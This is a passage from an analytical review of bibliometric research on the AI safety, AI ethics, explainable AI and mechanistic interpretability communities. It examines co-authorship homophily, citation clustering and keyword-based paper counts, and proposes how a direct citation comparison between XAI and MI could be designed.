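| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With the labels shuffled, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths, so only about five percentage points of the 58.0% can be attributed to the division into safety and ethics. The rest reflects the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people lie between almost any two groups. The larger gap from the rewired network shows that real collaboration runs through its most connected members more than random linking would, but this is a property of the whole network rather than of safety and ethics in particular.

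Roytburg and Miller also treat the fall to 0.0% as a sign of extreme fragility, but the share falls to 0.0% in both null models too. This is probably because the top 1% of the 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors removes all of them. They write that the drop "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but this is not true for the top 5%, whose share fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. A falling share also does not show that the camps have lost contact, since the remaining paths may run through other people.

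Homophily gives better evidence that prominent authors connect the camps. It rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, so those authors evidently collaborated across the boundary more than others did. They make up almost a tenth of the network, though, so they are not a small group.

The distances between authors are similarly ambiguous. Within five steps of collaboration, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels. But according to the appendix, 23.6% of safety pairs and only 15.0% of ethics pairs were connected within the same five steps, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. By seven steps, the gap between cross-camp pairs and the average for within-camp pairs was only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

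Even the 21.5% benchmark may be too high. If the three groups of pairs contain only pure authors, their average, weighted by the number of pairs, is about 18.6%, and shuffling labels among those authors should give roughly that value. The higher published figure suggests that the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors. Mixed authors are probably better connected, because people with more papers are more likely to have written about both subjects. If so, part of the shortfall reflects those extra connections rather than distance between the camps.

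The study gives fair evidence that specialists in safety and ethics prefer to work with others in their own field, but much weaker evidence that the communities are isolated and the link between them is fragile.

### Where interpretability falls

These results don't compare XAI with MI and can't be made to, because the keyword lists in Roytburg and Miller's appendix put "interpretability", "explainability" and "mechanistic interpretability" all under safety. "AI transparency" is also on the safety list, but "transparency" on its own is on the ethics list. A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants would therefore count towards safety if its abstract used "explainability", and towards ethics if it used "transparency" instead.

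XAI and MI researchers thus mostly ended up in the same camp, AI safety. The 83.1% figure does not measure whether the two groups ever wrote papers together, and XAI researchers working only with one another would make AI safety look more cohesive. The gap between safety and ethics is therefore not evidence of a gap between MI and XAI.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, divided the field differently. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Because they sorted papers by source rather than keyword, research on explanations for the people affected by a system fell largely under ethics, while research on sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis fell largely under safety. This is closer to the division between XAI and MI, but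 they compared the papers' texts, not who wrote them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics papers were mainly converging. They converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the two collections were in each year. The similarity rose over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more alike. If the trend is genuine, however, it fits with two groups taking up each other's subjects while still choosing co-authors from their own side.

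MI is also thinly represented in Roytburg and Miller's data. They excluded preprints because these are not peer reviewed, could lead to the same work being counted twice, and would be impractical to search without biasing the network. This is reasonable for a study of conferences, but it leaves little MI work in the first half of the study's period, before MI researchers turned to conferences. Growth came late, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 MI papers in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. Roytburg and Miller missed part of that growth because they could not include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Their two-paper minimum would also exclude an MI researcher with one conference paper and ten forum posts.

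XAI has a far larger literature than MI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications on XAI and 23 on MI for 2024 in the Web of Science database. The proportions at the twelve conferences will differ, but most of the interpretability authors in the safety camp may well be XAI researchers.

This gap in the evidence looks fixable because Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data. Someone could relabel the interpretability papers as XAI or MI and count the authors who appear in both groups. The MI group would be small and mostly very recent, but the count would at least measure overlap between XAI and MI.

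### A map of 200 safety papers

The 2026 map, by contrast, covers 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 that a team of social-science PhD students picked by hand, aiming to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers, found more through social media, forums and prominent researchers' publication lists, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

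The average paper must therefore have had at least nine authors. To limit the influence of papers with many authors, the team weighted each link by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. The 45 links from a ten-author paper then weigh 1/3 each, or 15 in total, compared with 1 for a two-author paper, so papers with many authors still have much more influence on the network.

More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single co-authorship network, but academics and company researchers formed distinct clusters within it. Under 10% of authors had listed more than one affiliation across their papers, but this group made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. Most had moved between universities and industry in mid-career.

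The team then drew a second network, in which each point is an institution. Here they report an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity coefficients, which *Mixing patterns in networks* proposed as simple measures of whether like connects with like, correct homophily for chance. The version for categories, as given in NetworkX's *Node Assortativity Coefficients and Correlation Measures*, the documentation of a software library for analysing networks, amounts to

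r = (observed share of links within groups − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

A value of 0 means that links within groups are as common as chance would predict, and 1 means that every link stays within a group. The team does not say which grouping its 0.087 refers to, but the discussion suggests type of institution: university, company or non-profit. If chance would put 40% of links between institutions of the same type, for example, a coefficient of 0.087 would correspond to about 45%. Universities, companies and non-profits in the sample thus collaborated across types almost as often as they would have if type made no difference.

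The large company laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were a partial exception. They had produced more of the papers than any other institutions, yet they ranked well below elite universities on a measure that rewards links to other well-linked institutions. The team reads this as a sign that the companies are more insular. That is compatible with the low assortativity, because a paper written entirely inside one company presumably adds no link between institutions and so doesn't change the coefficient.

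When the team asked readers for comments, most of the criticism was about the sample. One commenter thought 200 papers were far too few and named several training programmes and non-profits whose publications would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. They also pointed out that fellowship programmes use mentors from universities and companies, which might make universities look more central than they are. The team acknowledged the problem and added that fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation. Another commenter objected that choosing the canon from particular communities' reading lists shapes the conclusions, and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has been cited by about 5,000 papers.

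Thieser, one of the map's creators, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which people or institutions would balance the selection. The objection matters especially for the finding of a single connected network. A collection built by following well-known researchers will include the same names many times, and those names link the papers together. Such a search is also most likely to miss newcomers and outsiders, who might form separate groups.

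The map also doesn't compare AI safety with other fields. Thieser wrote that the team had considered comparing it with another area of computer science, or another technology with close ties to industry, to find out whether its position between sectors is unusual. Without that comparison, a coefficient of 0.087 could be specific to AI safety or ordinary for a young technical field.

### Why both results can be right

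Applying the assortativity formula to Roytburg and Miller's two-camp figures gives (0.831 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.66. The map's value is much lower, at 0.087, but the two values measure different divisions. Roytburg and Miller labelled people by topic and ignored their employers, while the map covers papers on a single topic and labels institutions by type.

Suppose a safety paper has three authors, one each from a university, a company and a non-profit. In Roytburg and Miller's network, it adds three links within the safety camp, which raises homophily. On the map, it adds three links between different types of institution, which lowers assortativity. If most safety papers were like this one, safety researchers would write mainly with each other but across types of institution, which would produce the results both studies report.

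The map's creators set out to collect only safety papers, so they could not have found a divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller could not have found that company laboratories keep to themselves. This second pattern may matter more for MI, because so much of its early work came from Anthropic, but the map doesn't separate MI from the rest of AI safety.

### Collaboration without co-authorship

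Both studies also share the weaknesses of co-authorship as evidence, including ambiguity about what it means. Thieser's team considered using citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and judged the meaning of a citation to be much more ambiguous than that of co-authorship.

Much joint work never leads to a co-authored paper. Laudel, in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about their collaborations and found that about half were not mentioned in formal publications and about a third were mentioned only in the acknowledgements. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016), in *What is co-authorship?*, observe that people also become authors for many reasons besides collaborating, and that analysts still use co-authorship to measure collaboration "despite knowing better".

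*What is Research Collaboration?* calls co-authorship "no more than a partial indicator" of collaboration and adds that institutions can appear to collaborate even when no two people have. On the map, a single researcher who lists both a university and a company on one paper may create a link between them, and the team found that people with several affiliations keep the network connected.

The collaboration missing from conference records is unlikely to be spread evenly across the three communities. Transformer describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside academia, and MI developed largely within that ecosystem. Conference records don't show collaboration such as debugging a colleague's experiment over Slack or commenting at length on a forum draft. Most of those exchanges probably took place among MI and safety researchers,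 since XAI researchers seldom used the same forums. If so, conference papers understate how closely MI and AI safety researchers work together, and a fuller record would reveal much less additional collaboration between MI and XAI.

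## Who cites whom

Two communities that share few authors may still cite each other's work. No study appears to have counted how often XAI and MI papers do so, but analysts have counted citations within XAI, within NLP and around AI safety. Those counts give some idea of what a direct comparison might find and of several ways it could mislead.

### Early maps

*Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) approached explanation from human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems. It used topic modelling and network analysis to map the connections among 289 core papers on explanations and explainable systems and 12,412 papers that cited them. These covered interpretable machine learning, algorithmic accountability, cognitive psychology, context-aware computing and research on how people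 learn to use software. Some of these areas were closely connected, while others were mostly isolated. HCI research on explanation had developed largely apart from machine-learning research on the same subject. XAI was therefore already divided in 2018, when Olah's mechanistic work was only beginning, so MI did not break away from a unified field.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, later published a citation map of AI safety. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups publications into clusters according to who cites whom. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained safety keywords. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight, which together contained 15,197 papers. Three were mainly about robustness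 (keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), two about interpretability, and three about reward learning (having a system infer its goals from people).

Both interpretability clusters look like XAI. The larger one, with 3,521 papers, covered techniques for making machine-learning models easier to understand. The other, with 1,483, covered extracting decision rules from neural networks. The most cited paper by far was a 2014 study by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus on visualising what image networks respond to.

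Two clusters that Toner and Acharya left out of the eight are more revealing. One had 548 papers, mostly on NLP, and included research on how neural networks represent language. Toner and Acharya judged about 16% of it relevant to interpretability, though they called that estimate especially tentative. The other had 1,268 papers and contained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, along with Ray Kurzweil's predictions about the future of computing. They described this cluster in an appendix because it was not mainly technical. By 2021, most XAI research, some of the research on language representations and the best-known texts of AI safety were in different citation clusters.

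This fits the idea of separate communities, but it is weak evidence of how separate they were. A paper can belong to only one cluster, and Toner and Acharya didn't report how often the clusters cited one another. They also chose clusters more by topic than by community. Much of the reward-learning research seemed to be about making robots respond better to users, and Toner and Acharya considered it an awkward fit with AI safety. They rated one reward-learning cluster 81% relevant in one table and 56% in another, which shows how much these ratings depend on judgement. The map predates August 2021, so it could not include the research on transformer circuits that brought MI to language models.

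*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, by Alon Jacovi, looked at citations between disciplines within XAI. Jacovi gathered 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022, starting with a search for papers whose title and abstract matched at least two keywords. The keywords included "interpretability", "saliency" and "feature attribution", but none were specific to MI. The search would have missed a paper whose abstract contained "mechanistic interpretability" but no other keywords, because it would have matched only once. Jacovi also added papers from curated lists and hand-picked some heavily cited ones, but MI papers were still much less likely to be included than papers on saliency maps.

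Computer-science papers on XAI cited psychology papers on XAI more often than the reverse. Between computer science and medicine, most citations went the other way, from medical papers to computer-science papers. Differences in group size don't explain these imbalances, because the number of citations expected by chance between two groups is the same in both directions. The imbalances don't show how often the two groups cite each other overall.

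Jacovi also found that a few papers could account for much of the apparent contact between fields. "Accountable Algorithms" received 44.4% of the citations that computer scientists working on XAI made to law papers. A citation count alone would greatly overstate how widely these researchers had read in law. Citations to MI could easily be just as concentrated, because a handful of papers from Anthropic are far better known than the rest.

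### Silos and gaps within XAI

Cunningham and Greene (2024) studied a larger body of XAI research, with 20,604 papers joined by 306,668 citations. They used the citations, rather than disciplines, to group the papers into research areas, and found 435 areas across their yearly snapshots. They then calculated how densely the papers in each area cited those in the others.

A low density between two areas may just reflect their different topics, as with research on explaining tumour scans and research on explaining credit scores. Cunningham and Greene therefore fitted a regression that predicts how much two areas should cite each other, and looked for pairs that fell well short. For example, if the regression predicted 40 citations between two areas and there were only 5, that pair would be a candidate for what they call a "knowledge gap". They call an area a "knowledge silo" if it exchanges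 few citations with the rest of the field.

They found that XAI's current topics made only limited use of the older research in machine learning, statistics and psychology that underlies the field, and that some topics used it more than others. Certain application domains were silos. Some XAI areas on related subjects also cited each other less than expected, although their researchers would probably benefit from reading each other's work. These gaps are leads rather than firm results. The 435 areas form more than 94,000 pairs, so some pairs will have fewer citations than the regression predicts just by chance. Others may have fewer because the regression leaves out a good reason for the two areas not to cite each other.

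None of these findings concerns MI, and there was very little indexed MI research at the time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only three publications using the term in Web of Science for 2022 and nine for 2023. So few papers would hardly form their own area, and the clustering would probably have put them in a larger group on, say, visualising neural networks. The regression would still be a good way to compare XAI with MI, because it would show whether they cite each other less than similar pairs of areas do.

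Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, used a different method, bibliographic coupling, to analyse more recent XAI papers. This method links two papers if they cite the same works, even if neither cites the other. They collected 3,628 journal articles from 2017 to 2025 with "XAI", "explainable AI" or "explainable artificial intelligence" in the title. They could use 3,488 of these, which they sorted into 22 groups by shared references and, separately, into 29 themes by shared keywords.

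The largest group, with 475 articles, relied on surveys and conceptual papers about explanation. Others formed around visual explanations for image networks (434 articles), models built from many decision trees (380), and LIME and SHAP (284). SHAP is a popular feature-attribution method that uses game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. None of the 22 groups formed around mechanistic interpretability.

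If XAI authors had taken up the MI literature, it should appear in the theme on NLP and large language models, which contained 218 articles. Only one group had a stable link to that theme, and its shared references concerned cancer. These authors were apparently applying language models to medicine, and they were not drawing on a common body of MI research.

This is the most direct evidence so far on how often XAI papers cite MI. It suggests that they rarely do, but it can't establish a rate. Aria and colleagues named each group after its most characteristic references, so occasional MI citations scattered across all 22 groups would not show up. They also left out conference papers, where XAI authors interested in MI seem more likely to publish. The collection also doesn't show how often MI papers cite XAI.

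The 22 groups also shared surprisingly few references. Only 15 of the 231 possible pairs were closer than chance in their references, while 94 were closer than chance in their keywords but not in their references. XAI authors in different areas seem to use much the same vocabulary but cite different works. A low citation rate between XAI and MI might therefore be no lower than the rate between two ordinary areas of XAI, and if so, it would be weak evidence of a split.

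### Interpretability's readers in NLP

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, examined whether interpretability research had influenced the rest of NLP, because critics said it produced few usable results. They built a citation graph from the 2018 to 2023 papers of ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, plus the works those papers cited and the works that cited them. The graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The conferences had placed 477 of the papers in the interpretability and analysis track. For papers from elsewhere, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract.

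Most citations to the interpretability papers came from papers that the classifier assigned to other tracks. Interpretability papers also had the second-highest median betweenness centrality of any track, after papers on large language models. This measure, also used to find bridge authors, here reflects how often a paper lies on the shortest citation chains between other papers. A high value suggests that interpretability papers help connect different parts of NLP.

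The classifier is a weak point. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many papers it finds for each label, was 0.61 out of 1. Some errors are harmless because many papers could reasonably go in more than one track. But in a check against 556 hand-labelled papers, the classifier found only 42% of the interpretability papers, although it was right about every one it found. Mosbach and colleagues say this makes their estimates conservative, but it probably inflates the share of citations that come from outside interpretability. When the classifier mistakes an interpretability paper for a machine-translation paper, that paper's citations of interpretability work are counted as coming from outside the field.

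They repeated the count using only conference papers whose tracks they knew. Those papers cited interpretability papers 2,283 times, and 846 of the citations (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers. The main finding holds, since nearly two thirds came from outside the interpretability track.

The same figures, however, show that interpretability papers cite their own track far more often than other tracks do. They made up about 7% of the papers with a listed track but supplied more than five times that share of the citations to interpretability papers. The other tracks also varied widely in how often they cited interpretability work. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in the track on large language models, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

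This is good evidence that NLP researchers read interpretability papers. It doesn't show contact between XAI and MI, because Mosbach and colleagues' category includes feature attribution, probing, MI, and studies of training or bias. If an MI paper cites an attribution paper in the same track, the citation counts only as one within interpretability. If a summarisation paper cites a probing study, the citation counts as influence outside interpretability, but neither XAI nor MI need be involved. The high centrality doesn't show contact either, since a paper can connect summarisation with translation without connecting XAI with MI.

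The starting collection also leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the forums and company blogs. Work from these venues enters the graph only if it cites an ACL or EMNLP paper or is cited by one. A large part of the MI literature is therefore missing, including most citations between MI posts. But Mosbach and colleagues have released their data, so someone could divide the 477 papers by method and count the citations between attribution and MI papers. That would measure contact between the two within NLP, where it is probably greatest.

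### What to collect for a direct test

A proper comparison of XAI and MI would have to include forum posts. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), an attempt to assemble the alignment literature, covers 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, as well as 28,259 from LessWrong for comparison. Many of these posts have nothing to do with interpretability, but a database without forum posts would miss a large part of what MI researchers wrote and read before 2023.

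A collection of only journal and conference papers would also miss some of XAI's citations to MI. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) cites Alignment Forum posts on testing and criticising MI, and a LessWrong post on how useful MI is, alongside papers on what explanation means in XAI.

Posts are harder to count, however, because the same research may appear as a post, a preprint and a conference paper, which the analyst must merge, and because posts usually cite by hyperlink rather than in a reference list. Aria and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with journal articles, because Scopus records the same cited work in several forms. After they merged these forms, the number of references shared by at least two articles rose from 8,694 to 16,270. The groups changed so much that agreement between the old and new versions was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is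 identical. Blog posts have no standard citation format, so careless matching could easily make MI look more isolated than it is.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) have already built a graph of about 13,000 papers and research blogs that might serve as part of the collection. They built it to give background knowledge to *Mechanist*, a system of AI agents that proposes and runs experiments on how AI models work. Most of the documents came from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works that also supplies citation links. A language model labelled each document by its object of study, setting and method. Three people checked 100 records and judged more than 90% of the labels accurate.

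The graph is far too broad to stand for the MI community. Its 13,000 documents would be hard to reconcile with the few dozen indexed publications that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found, unless most of the documents never use the term "mechanistic interpretability". Wang and colleagues also list SHAP among eleven families of mechanism methods, alongside circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders. Under this definition, a citation from one SHAP paper to another would count as MI citing MI. An analyst could avoid this by using the method labels to move the SHAP papers to XAI and keep the circuit studies in MI.

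Other problems would be harder to fix. The blogs come mainly from two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, and Wang and colleagues mention no forums. They added the blogs from outside OpenAlex, so these probably lack the citation links that the papers have. Even papers in OpenAlex can lack citation data. Only 72% of the disinformation papers that Aria and colleagues collected from it had any references recorded. The graph also presumably excludes most applied XAI research, such as a study that uses LIME to explain loan decisions. It would need to be paired with a collection of XAI papers, perhaps Jacovi's extended beyond 2022.

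### How to label the papers

Because the answer could depend on who counts as MI, an analyst should label the collection in at least three ways, including by venue and by author, and report all the results. Labeling by venue would put an Alignment Forum post in MI and a paper from an XAI conference in XAI. This is easy to do but little help with NeurIPS papers, because both communities publish there. Labeling by author would use the community through which the lead authors entered the field, as Saphra and Wiegreffe do. This fits the question best, but it takes so much work that a random sample of a few hundred papers may be the most anyone can manage.

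Labels by method are easier to apply at scale. *Position* (2026), an audit of explainability papers at machine-learning conferences, records separately whether a paper is primarily about feature attribution or saliency maps and whether it is primarily about MI. These answers would sort papers directly into the two groups. A paper that compares an attribution method with a circuit analysis might fit both, and the analyst should count such papers separately because they may account for many of the citations between the groups.

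Existing labels can be wrong for this purpose. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts 69,290 papers into classes, one of which covers aligning, securing and interpreting highly capable AI systems, while another includes XAI, truthfulness and reliability. These classes match the division between MI and XAI more closely than Roytburg and Miller's keywords, which put both in AI safety. But they separate papers by the kind of system and risk they address, so an MI study of how a tiny network does arithmetic might not count as safety research at all.

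A citation analysis should label NLP interpretability separately. The NLP researchers quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe complained about specific papers, and Belinkov said that one of those papers had overlooked about five years of work. If such omissions were typical, MI papers up to 2023 would have cited NLP interpretability much less than the size of that field would predict. If they cited it about as often as expected, the complaints were about exceptions.

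### What the results would mean

Once the papers are labelled, the analyst could calculate observed-to-expected ratios for each year in both directions, using only the references in that year's new papers. These ratios correct for the size of each literature, which is important here. If Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's counts for 2024 (23 publications on MI and 1,963 on XAI) reflected the two literatures, MI would make up just over 1% of the total. By chance, an XAI paper with 20 references across the two would cite MI 0.23 times on average, and about four in five such papers would not cite it at all. An XAI researcher who found no MI in three or four reference lists could easily conclude, wrongly, that XAI researchers were ignoring MI.

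In the other direction, an MI paper that cited at random would give almost 99% of its references to XAI. An MI paper that split its references evenly between the two fields would therefore have a ratio of only about 0.5 towards XAI, even though it would look balanced to readers. The true proportions are less extreme, because the database count misses so much MI work, but each direction would still need a different expected share.

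The possible trends have different meanings:

| XAI's ratio towards MI | MI's ratio towards XAI | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | The groups are converging in what they read |
| stays flat | rises | MI authors are catching up on XAI, but XAI authors are not taking up MI |
| rises | stays flat | XAI authors are adopting MI results without much return |
| stays flat | stays flat | The groups coexist, even if raw citations between them multiply |
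| falls | falls | The groups are drifting apart |

The levels of the ratios matter as well as their trends. If both ratios are flat, the two groups may have cited each other at close to the expected rate all along (0.9, say) or far less than expected (0.1). The ratios between areas within XAI would be a useful baseline, given how little Aria and colleagues' groups had in common. If XAI areas typically cite each other at 0.3 of the expected rate and XAI cites MI at the same rate, MI is no further from XAI than XAI's areas are from one another.

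Citations should also be counted by their purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of MI, cites Zachary Lipton's work and a paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, both standard references in XAI, to make the point that interpretability research has diverse motives and methods. This shows a connection between the fields, but a limited one. An MI paper that tested its results against SHAP would show a closer relationship, while one that cited saliency maps only to dismiss them would arguably show distance. Mosbach and colleagues used the database Semantic Scholar, which labels citations as background, use of methods or comparison of results, and found that influential interpretability papers received mostly background citations. If only background citations between XAI and MI increased, the convergence would be modest.

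The most interesting result might be that MI's ratios towards XAI and NLP interpretability rise when the analyst sorts papers by method but stay flat when the analyst sorts them by author. The most likely explanation would be that researchers from the older communities had started doing MI and kept citing the work they already knew, while the original MI community's citation habits had changed little. This result seems more probable than a uniform rise because so many NLP researchers have adopted the MI label since 2024.

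## Where the papers appear and what they call themselves

Any count of citations or co-authors in MI depends on where the analyst looks for papers and which words they search for. The places where researchers publish and the terms they use have both changed quickly. Researchers who once posted their results on forums now submit them to conferences, and some who never used the word "mechanistic" now put it in their titles.

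### From forum posts to conference papers

*Understanding AI alignment research*, by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, gives the most detailed breakdown of the earlier mix, based on alignment texts they collected up to early 2022. The collection contains 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal sites, 707 preprints, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 other reports and 23 books. Preprints make up about 12% of the roughly 6,060 texts, but that total counts some work twice because authors often cross-posted from their blogs to the forum.

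The collection covers alignment in general and is a poor sample of MI. It includes 49 articles from Distill, the online journal that published the early work on curve detectors. But it lists no Anthropic site as a source, so it probably misses much of the work that brought MI to language models.

Kirchner and colleagues sorted the posts and preprints into five clusters with similar text. The theoretical clusters tended to contain forum posts, and the applied ones preprints. None of the five was about interpretability, but the closest was an applied cluster on systems such as language models, so MI researchers may have used the forum less than alignment researchers as a whole. This is compatible with Saphra and Wiegreffe's report that few MI findings appeared in academic venues before mid-2023, because preprints don't have to be published at a conference.

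The balance between forum posts and preprints also depended on what counted as alignment research. The number of preprints on Kirchner and colleagues' hand-built list fell sharply after 2019, and they suspected that the list had missed recent work. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment preprints from other AI papers that those preprints cited. Given one of each, it ranked the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. Running it over the AI section of a preprint server added 4,621 papers. Forum posts outnumber preprints by three to one on the hand-built list, but with these additions preprints outnumber forum posts by 2.5 to one.

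MI has since moved towards academic venues. Its first dedicated workshop, at ICML in 2024, drew more than 140 submissions, according to the workshop's organisers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, in September 2025. Researchers still use the forums. For example, the organisers of an April 2026 workshop on statistical physics and AI safety summarised its talks in a LessWrong post, *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*.

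### A hundred papers in 2025

Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban measured the growth of MI at large conferences in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They took 80,814 papers from the main programmes of ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract terms from the titles and any author-supplied keywords, then merged different forms of the same term. They found 13 MI papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 papers came from three of the five conferences.

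The 2025 count is 3.7 times the 2024 count, but the conferences also grew, from 14,399 papers to 19,800. MI's share of the papers grew by a factor of 2.7, from 0.19% to 0.51%, which is still fast growth but leaves MI at about one paper in 200.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that MI could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, which would mean growing by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 each year. Their paper also presents an early-warning method for topics about to surge, and a reader could easily take the projection for its output. But the method only flags topics and does not predict numbers of papers. It flags a topic that meets four conditions:

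- it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years;
- it grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years;
- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences;
- it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

MI meets all four. Khanbayov and Kurban base the figure of 300 to 500 on their expectation that the pressure to understand models will increase as models become larger and more consequential. They give no calculation for it.

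They tested the flags on 223 topics as of 2022, using thresholds set on data from 2017 to 2021, and checked which topics at least tripled in the next three years. The method flagged 71 topics, of which 19 tripled (27% precision). It caught 63% of the 30 topics that tripled (its recall). Since 13.5% of all 223 topics tripled, flagged topics were about twice as likely to triple as topics overall, but most of them did not.

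This gives the projection little support. Tripling from 2025 would take MI to 300 papers, the bottom of the projected range. About one in four flagged topics tripled within three years, and the projection allows only two years. MI could still grow without reaching that range. Federated learning, which was flagged but did not triple, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, and the same growth would give MI 250 papers.

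The method also missed the plain term "interpretability", which was too old to meet the first condition. Its use grew 4.4-fold after 2022, while the conferences grew about 2.3-fold. This suggests that interpretability research itself expanded, because the older term would probably have stalled if researchers had simply replaced it with "mechanistic interpretability". However, this inference would not hold if the software counted many MI papers under both terms.

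### How labels change the counts

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's searches of Web of Science, which covers all the sciences, show how the gap between XAI and MI has changed:

| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | "Mechanistic interpretability" | XAI publications per MI publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | 3 | 311 |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 9 | 142 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 23 | 85 |

The ratio is falling quickly, but mainly because MI started with almost no publications. XAI added 689 publications between 2023 and 2024, thirty times MI's total for 2024.

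Khanbayov and Kurban rank topics at the large AI conferences by volume and growth. "Interpretability" comes twelfth, and no term containing "explainable" or "explainability" makes the top twenty. Authors may use several such terms for XAI papers, which would lower each term's rank. Even so, the XAI label seems to be much more common in the wider scientific literature than at the conferences where MI is growing.

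When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for MI papers, one problem was irrelevant results, which were most common in PubMed, a medical database. One such result combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Adding "neural networks" to the search phrase excluded too many relevant papers, so they added "machine learning" instead, which still excluded some.

A label search can miss many mechanistic papers. *Position*, an audit of explainability papers, classed 19% of 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 as mechanistic, or about 117. Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword search found only 40 for those years, although it covered more conferences. Even its count for 2025 was below 117.

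| Where the papers came from | What made a paper count | Period | MI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" | 2024 | 23 |
| Main programmes of five AI conferences | MI among the extracted keywords | 2023–2024 | 40 |
| The same five conferences | MI among the extracted keywords | 2025 | 100 |
| Explainability papers at fewer conferences | the auditors' classification | 2023–2024 | about 117 |
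| First MI workshop | the authors' decision to submit | 2024 | more than 140 |

The workshop figure counts submissions, including any the organisers rejected, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the gap between 40 and 117 is hard to explain except by how papers are labelled. A paper on activation patching or sparse autoencoders can be mechanistic interpretability research even if its title and keywords mention only the technique.

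This also affects the measured growth rate. Suppose researchers wrote 80 mechanistic papers in 2024, a third of which used the label, and 120 in 2025, five sixths of which used it. A keyword search would find 27 papers in 2024 and 100 in 2025, a 3.7-fold rise, although the research had grown by only 50%. These figures are invented, and the true growth may well be higher than 50%. But many NLP researchers were adopting the MI label at this time, so some of the measured rise must be relabelling. Classifying the 2025 papers as the audit did would show how much.

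### What the venues invite

MI workshops are now held regularly at the largest machine-learning conferences. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that more than 600 people attended the second MI workshop, at NeurIPS 2025. They proposed the third, at ICML 2026, partly as a debate between "pragmatic" researchers, who want useful tools soon, and "ambitious" ones, who want a full account of how networks work.

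The organisers define the subject loosely. In its call for papers for NeurIPS 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any paper that helps people "use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This wording is close to the broad technical definition of "mechanistic". An NLP researcher could therefore submit an ordinary probing study, of the kind NLP interpretability had produced for years, without adding a causal test.

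The workshop is also non-archival, so its papers do not enter any formal proceedings (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Khanbayov and Kurban excluded workshop papers anyway, and acknowledge that this may undercount young topics.

Neu and Paquette (2026) chose the MI workshop and 43 others from 247 proposals for ICML 2026, as they report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. None of the announced titles contains "explainable" or "XAI". This is only weak evidence that machine-learning researchers have lost interest in XAI, because Neu and Paquette grouped similar proposals together, admit that personal taste played a part and don't say whether anyone proposed an XAI workshop.

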